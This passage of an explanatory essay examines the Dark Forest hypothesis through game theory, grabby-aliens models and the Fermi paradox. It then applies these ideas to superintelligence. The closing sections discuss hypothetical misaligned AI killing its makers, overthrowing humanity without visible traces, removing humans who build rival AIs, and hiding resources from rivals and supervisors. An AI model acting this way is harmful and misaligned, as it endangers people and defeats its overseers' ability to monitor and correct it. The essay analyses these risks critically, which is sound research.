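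The best reply is that a strike may be hard to notice and harder to trace. If an impact released as much energy as the one that killed the dinosaurs, all of it as light within one second, the flash would be about a thousandth as bright as the Sun. A distant observer would have to be watching the target's star at the right moment, and would learn that somebody had attacked but not necessarily who. The launch might reveal more. If the attacker pushes its weapon with lasers, for instance, the beams have to point towards the target, and anyone beyond it might see them.

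Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, consider what happens if attacks are anonymous. Dam describes one of their games as a volunteer's dilemma, in which every civilization wants a newly discovered planet destroyed but would prefer another to do it. If c is the cost of attacking and v is the benefit of having the planet destroyed, the chance that somebody attacks approaches 1 − c/v as the number of civilizations grows. If c is a tenth of v, that limit is 90 percent. But in the standard version of this game, each of a thousand civilizations would attack only about 0.2 percent of the time. Discovery can therefore be extremely dangerous even though nearly every civilization holds back. This supports the hiding claim, but the striking claim is false for almost any individual civilization.

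Jebari and Andrea Asker go further in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024) and argue that finding one civilization nearby should make us less inclined to attack it. The discovery would suggest that many more exist that we haven't seen, and that something keeps them from attacking one another, since both we and our neighbour are still here. If both sides reason this way, each will think the other unlikely to attack, so neither needs to strike first.

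The restraining mechanism is left unspecified, but the inference is somewhat persuasive. A neighbour's survival is better evidence of safety than Earth's own, because we could exist even if the neighbour had been destroyed. But it would be much weaker evidence if the neighbour had only recently become detectable, or if hunters hadn't reached it yet.

### When nobody knows who is watching

Korhonen and Yu both assume that third parties would tend to punish an attacker. Dam asks what a civilization can conclude if it assumes nothing about third parties. An unobserved third party might attack the civilization, help it, or destroy the neighbour it is worried about, and what the third party does might depend on whether the civilization strikes.

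Dam's main example is chosen to favour striking. A civilization, the defender, has located an aggressor that is certain to attack it in every period after the first. The defender survives a period without attacks with probability 0.9. The aggressor's attack kills the defender with probability 0.99, and the defender's strike destroys the aggressor with probability 0.9. Dam calculates how many of three periods the defender can expect to be alive to begin. Whatever it does, the defender is certain to begin the first and has a 90 percent chance of beginning the second. If it holds back, its chance of beginning the third is below 1 percent, for an expected total of 1.91 periods. If it strikes at once, that chance is about 73 percent, for an expected total of 2.63.

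Striking therefore gains 0.72 periods if nobody else is involved. The worst case for a striker is a third party that would have destroyed the aggressor anyway, before it could attack, and that then helps the defender if it held back and attacks it if it struck. In that case, striking loses almost 0.9 periods. If w is the probability that any unobserved third party acts, the defender can be sure that striking has the better expected result only while

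0.72(1 − w) ≥ 0.9w,

which means while w is at most 44.5 percent. Above that figure, some beliefs about the third party favour holding back, while others still favour striking.

The limit falls as more periods are added, to 39.8 percent with six periods after the first and 3.9 percent with two hundred. It falls this far only if third parties can make the defender almost certain to survive. If they never help, the limit in this example stays at about 47 percent. The limit is higher if third parties are too far away to respond quickly, reaching 76.8 percent with six later periods if no response can arrive before the fifth.

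Dam stresses that the results support neither striking nor restraint. If third parties may help as well as harm, and may be near enough to respond at once, the limit is below one half for every course of action, including doing nothing. Their presence can even make a strike safer. In another of Dam's examples, a strong hostile civilization can attack only once, and will attack the defender if the defender does nothing. If the defender strikes its neighbour instead, it reveals itself to a weak hostile civilization, which attacks first and has a 10 percent chance of success. The strong civilization then has less reason to expect the defender to survive until its weapon arrives, so it picks another target. On average, the defender begins 4.87 of seven periods, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

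Cases like this are contrived, but they show that restraint isn't necessarily safer just because someone might witness an attack. Korhonen and Yu must also assume that unseen observers are more likely to punish an attack than to ignore it or attack somebody else because of it. That is plausible, because an attacker has shown that it is dangerous, but there is no evidence about how such observers would behave.

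## Whether expanding beats hiding, for aliens and for AI

A civilization that hides is limited to the resources of roughly one planetary system, while one that expands gains the matter and energy of many and can't be ended by a single strike. Suppose a hunter attacks 50 settled systems and destroys each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all 50 fall is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent, so the civilization survives in at least one system about 99.5 percent of the time. A civilization with only one system would survive the same attack 10 percent of the time.

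The weak assumption here is that each colony's survival is independent of the others'. Colonies share technology and probably communicate, so a hunter that finds one may find the rest, and a weapon that works against one may work against all. Hunters would also attack a hider less often. If they are certain to find the expander but have only a 10 percent chance of finding a hider that occupies one system, the hider's risk of extinction is 9 percent. Expanding is then safer only if the chance of a single cause wiping out every colony is below about 8.5 percent.

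The Dark Forest hypothesis has a problem even if hiding is usually safer, because a single expander that escapes destruction is enough to break the silence. There has been plenty of time for one to spread. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is only 12.5 gigawatt-hours, and it could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

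Expansion may be patchy. In the simulations of *Exploring Fermi's Paradox using an Intragalactic Colonization Model* (2024), even dominant civilizations leave large gaps between their colonies, and small civilizations survive in those gaps. If Earth lies in such a gap, that could explain why nobody has colonized it, but not why we see no colonies beyond the gap.

### Whether hunters could stop an expander

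A defender of the hypothesis can reply that only hiders last because older civilizations destroy expanders early, but these hunters would have little time to strike. A hunter d light years away needs at least 2d years, because light from the first colony ship has to reach it and its weapon has to travel back. The 50 star systems nearest the Sun lie within about 16 light years. An expander moving at 10 percent of the speed of light could reach them all in 160 years, and only a hunter within 80 light years could strike before then. Putting a hunter that close to every planet in the galaxy would take roughly ten million hunters, evenly spread.

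The reply works better if expansion is slow. At 1 percent of the speed of light, the limit is 800 light years, and about ten thousand hunters would be enough. The hunters would benefit further if each colony took time to build up. Even so, the hunters must have arisen first nearly everywhere, because an expander that starts in an empty region may soon have far more resources than any hider.

Hunters could cover the galaxy more easily by stationing probes near every star, as in the Berserker scenario. But then the hunters would have expanded too, and hiding would no longer explain the silence.

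### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) present the best-known model of expansion in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. In their model, *grabby* aliens expand fast, visibly change the space they fill, and stop new civilizations like ours from arising there. Quiet aliens don't expand visibly.

The model assumes that evolution must get through several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilization. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so if their planets are habitable, more than 99 percent of civilizations should appear later than ours.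 Hanson and colleagues explain why we are so early by proposing that grabby aliens will eventually fill the universe, so any civilization that arises independently has to do so before then.

The chance that a grabby civilization has arisen in a given region by time t grows as (t/k)ⁿ, as long as no other has already taken it. Together with the expansion speed s, that makes three parameters, each of which Hanson and colleagues estimate from a different observation:

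- The power n comes from Earth's history. If all the hard steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, with a similar gap left at the end. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests about 12 steps, and Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests about 4. They take 6 as a middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.
- The timescale k comes from today's date, which they treat as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations arise.
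- The speed s comes from the empty sky. Expanders moving at a tenth of the speed of light would fill only a thousandth of the volume that their light had reached, so many observers would see them, usually as a region larger than the full moon. At nine tenths, they would fill 73 percent of it, and few observers would see them before they arrived.

The model implies that grabby aliens expand at more than half the speed of light and already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Grabby Aliens (2021), the team's press release, says such aliens appear about once per million galaxies. Our descendants could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

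Quiet civilizations can be more common than grabby ones, but only if very few of them ever become grabby. For the galaxy to have ever had even one other quiet civilization, there must be more than ten thousand quiet civilizations for each grabby one. If quiet civilizations last a million years on average, the ratio must exceed ten million to one for another to be active in the galaxy now.

A Dark Forest needs many more quiet civilizations. The required ratio of quiet civilizations to expanding ones grows in proportion to the number of quiet ones, so ten thousand hunters that never die out would require a ratio of about a hundred million to one. If one civilization in a hundred tried to expand, hunters could let only about one attempt in a million succeed.

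This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because hunters that destroy expanders could make the ratio that high. Hanson and colleagues exclude that possibility by assuming that quiet civilizations do not block grabby ones. Their result still shows how reliable the hunters would have to be.

The case for grabby aliens is open to doubt. If planets around small, long-lived stars are uninhabitable, perhaps because of stellar flares, humanity may not be early, and there is less need for a deadline to explain its timing. Hanson and colleagues answer that this objection assumes advanced life can arise only in conditions much like Earth's.

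In *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, Barta (2023) raises an anthropic objection, one based on what observers should expect to be. If we are a random sample of all observers, and grabby aliens will fill the universe, we should expect to be grabby aliens. The model therefore explains our surprisingly early date but makes it surprising that we are not grabby aliens. One reply is to compare ourselves only with civilizations that arose independently, as Hanson and colleagues do when they use our date, but Barta finds this arbitrary. Another is that grabby aliens are unconscious machines, which Barta finds unappealing. The objection is a serious problem for the argument from our early date, but not for the simpler point that one successful expander would break the silence.

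### Expanding quietly, or being alone

Civilizations might avoid the choice between hiding and expanding by spreading without visibly changing anything. They might do this to avoid enemies, to keep distant colonies from drifting apart, or to study younger civilizations. They could let life arise in their territory and intervene only when another civilization threatened to become a rival. Hanson and colleagues allow that alien regions may look only subtly different from the rest of the sky, in which case we can't infer anything about how fast they expand from the fact that we don't see any.

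Ivliev thinks machines run by AI would expand roughly as follows. A civilization could launch one probe a year for ten thousand years, enough for every star within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, the civilization would have between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years. Ivliev concludes that no old civilization with this ability has existed close enough to reach us, since we would expect to find traces of its probes nearby. That inference is weak, because we could easily have missed a 10-kilogram object in the asteroid belt.

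A civilization that expands quietly gives up less by hiding, since it can gain safety by settling many places without becoming conspicuous. But it still has to leave most of its stars' energy unused, and a single faction that refuses could reveal everyone. A loyal majority might be able to suppress such factions, at least if they start small. Quiet expansion is also more consistent with the claim that civilizations hide than with the claim that they strike others, because if quiet expanders reached the solar system long ago, they have tolerated life on Earth ever since.

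The rival explanation is that no other civilizations exist. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show how using a single best guess for each uncertain factor can make this seem far less likely than it is. In their example, the chance of a civilization arising at a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the average, 0.1, for each gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Using the full range of each factor raises that chance to 21 percent, because a few very low factors are enough to rule out civilizations almost everywhere.

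Before considering that we have detected no other civilizations, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 percent, based on its own estimates of the uncertainties. The lack of detections raises this to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on the observations used. The highest figure assumes that other civilizations would have settled our part of the galaxy by now, which is also the premise of the objection from expansion.

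Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that any other civilizations in the galaxy would all be hidden from us. On the same figures, the silence then raises the chance that we are alone only to about 91 percent, and raises the chance that others exist but are hidden from about 5 to 8 percent. The silence therefore makes the Dark Forest a little more likely, but it adds much more to the chance that we are alone.

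### Alien superintelligence

Some writers apply the Dark Forest hypothesis to *superintelligence*, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be AIs, and that they will endanger us. In his account, they may destroy us as a precaution, as in the Dark Forest, or colonize our system for its resources and to keep rivals from getting there first.

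Naudé supports the first reason with a simple game. Earth can broadcast or stay silent. If it broadcasts, the aliens can reply, stay silent or strike. Striking gives them a positive payoff because it removes a possible future threat, and every other outcome gives them zero. They would therefore strike, so Earth should stay silent. But the game leaves out the benefits of contact, the resources a strike uses, the chance that it fails and the chance that others witness it. Any positive payoff for striking would give the same answer, so the game adds little to the case for first strikes.

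The two reasons are also hard to combine. To reconcile colonization with the silence, Naudé suggests that colonies spread unevenly, that grabby aliens haven't arrived yet, or that hardly any civilizations get far enough to expand. Each of these explains the silence without anyone hiding, which removes much of the reason to believe in a Dark Forest. Grabby aliens also wouldn't wait for a message before taking Earth, so staying silent could protect us only from hunters who listen but don't expand.

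Naudé concludes that humanity should accelerate its own AI, since we may need it for defence. If the danger is grabby aliens, there is no hurry. Even if they arrive in 200 million years, a thousand-year delay to make AI safe would use 0.0005 percent of that time. AI might help sooner against hunters nearby, but the expansion into space that Naudé also recommends would make us easier for them to notice.

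Naudé acknowledges that attributing human motives to AIs may be a mistake. De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, expects an alien AI to see a biological civilization as neither a threat nor a resource, and to ignore or study it. That is plausible if the AI is far ahead and content with what it has, but less so if the biological civilization may soon build its own superintelligence, which would be the most direct example of a technological explosion.

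### Misaligned AI and the silence

A different argument is that civilizations disappear because they build AI that destroys them. Ivliev attributes a version of this to Michael Garrett, who suggests that AI may end civilizations before they have settled other planets. But a *misaligned* superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might want as much matter and energy as it could get. It would then expand in its makers' place and be just as visible as any other grabby alien.

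This is a good objection to the idea that expansionist AI explains the silence, but it doesn't show that AI is safe. An AI could kill its makers even if it couldn't expand or didn't want to. It could also expand so fast that hardly anyone sees it coming. According to Ivliev, Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that rational AI might see little point in large-scale expansion. Ivliev replies that even a cautious AI would want copies of itself and its knowledge around other stars, as insurance.

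Others have proposed that the Dark Forest would make a new superintelligence cooperate, because it could never rule out that older superintelligences were watching and would destroy it if it acted aggressively. They argue that it could gain only a finite amount from conquest, while its loss might be infinite.

Infinite losses count against every option. Older superintelligences might punish aggression, but they might equally destroy any new rival, which could make grabbing resources quickly safer. Dam shows that without assumptions about unobserved agents, a high enough chance that one of them will act can favour either striking or restraint. An AI that feared detection could also overthrow humanity without producing anything visible from another star, and it might see humans who broadcast or build rival AIs as a risk worth removing. Fear of older superintelligences is more likely to discourage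 giant engineering projects than to protect us.

### Rival AIs on Earth

In *A Dark Forest of ASIs* (2025), on the blog Continuations, the investor Albert Wenger applies the Dark Forest hypothesis to several superintelligences on Earth. Wenger opposes a single national project to build one, partly because nuclear deterrence worked only once two powers had the bomb. If there were many superintelligences, each might avoid visibly accumulating resources because it expected the others to attack if it became too powerful. Wenger finds this somewhat reassuring but admits that they might also gang up on humanity.

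Whether a Dark Forest would form depends on Ou's five conditions, and they hold much less well on Earth than between the stars:

| Condition | Between AI systems on Earth |
|---|---|
| No authority can enforce agreements | Partly holds. Governments and companies can shut systems down today, but might not be able to control a superintelligence. |
| Intentions are unverifiable | Partly holds. Developers can copy a system, test it and examine its internal workings, but can't yet reliably establish its goals. |
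| Exchanges are slow | Fails. A signal can travel to the far side of the planet and back in about 0.13 seconds. |
| Technological explosion is possible | Plausibly holds, if AI can rapidly improve AI. |
| Striking first brings an advantage | Uncertain. Cyberattacks can be fast and hard to trace, but a surviving copy could retaliate. |

The delay condition would fail even for an AI that thought a million times faster than a human, because 0.13 seconds would seem to it like only a day and a half. A rival could still make a dangerous leap between inspections, but people can inspect more often, which nobody can do for a star 100 light years away.

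Copies protect an AI much as colonies protect a civilization, but it is just as doubtful that they would fail independently. If every copy runs the same software, one flaw may disable them all, which makes a first strike more attractive than it would be against the same number of independent copies.

Dam's model, which applies to networks of autonomous AI agents as well as to civilizations, shows why inspection matters. In one example, an agent can collaborate for 60 periods after the first with a neighbour that is sure to collaborate in return. Whatever else the agent believes, collaborating is better than leaving the neighbour alone as long as the chance that an unobserved agent acts is at most 45.9 percent. If the agent knows its neighbour completely and can rule out help from unobserved agents, the limit rises to 85 percent. Cooperation can therefore be worthwhile despite considerable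 uncertainty about unobserved agents, but the agent has to know its neighbour.

Wenger's outcome would also be less reassuring for humans than for the AIs. An AI that hides its resources from rivals also hides them from the people trying to supervise it. It may stay small enough to avoid attack yet powerful enough to do great harm.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will forcibly stop rivals from racing to superintelligence, using cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The motive resembles the one Liu describes, since each state fears that another will suddenly become too powerful to resist. But states can issue warnings, negotiate inspections and disable a project without destroying the country that runs it. The threat of attack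 could still drive projects into hiding, which would make the projects that most need inspection the hardest to inspect.
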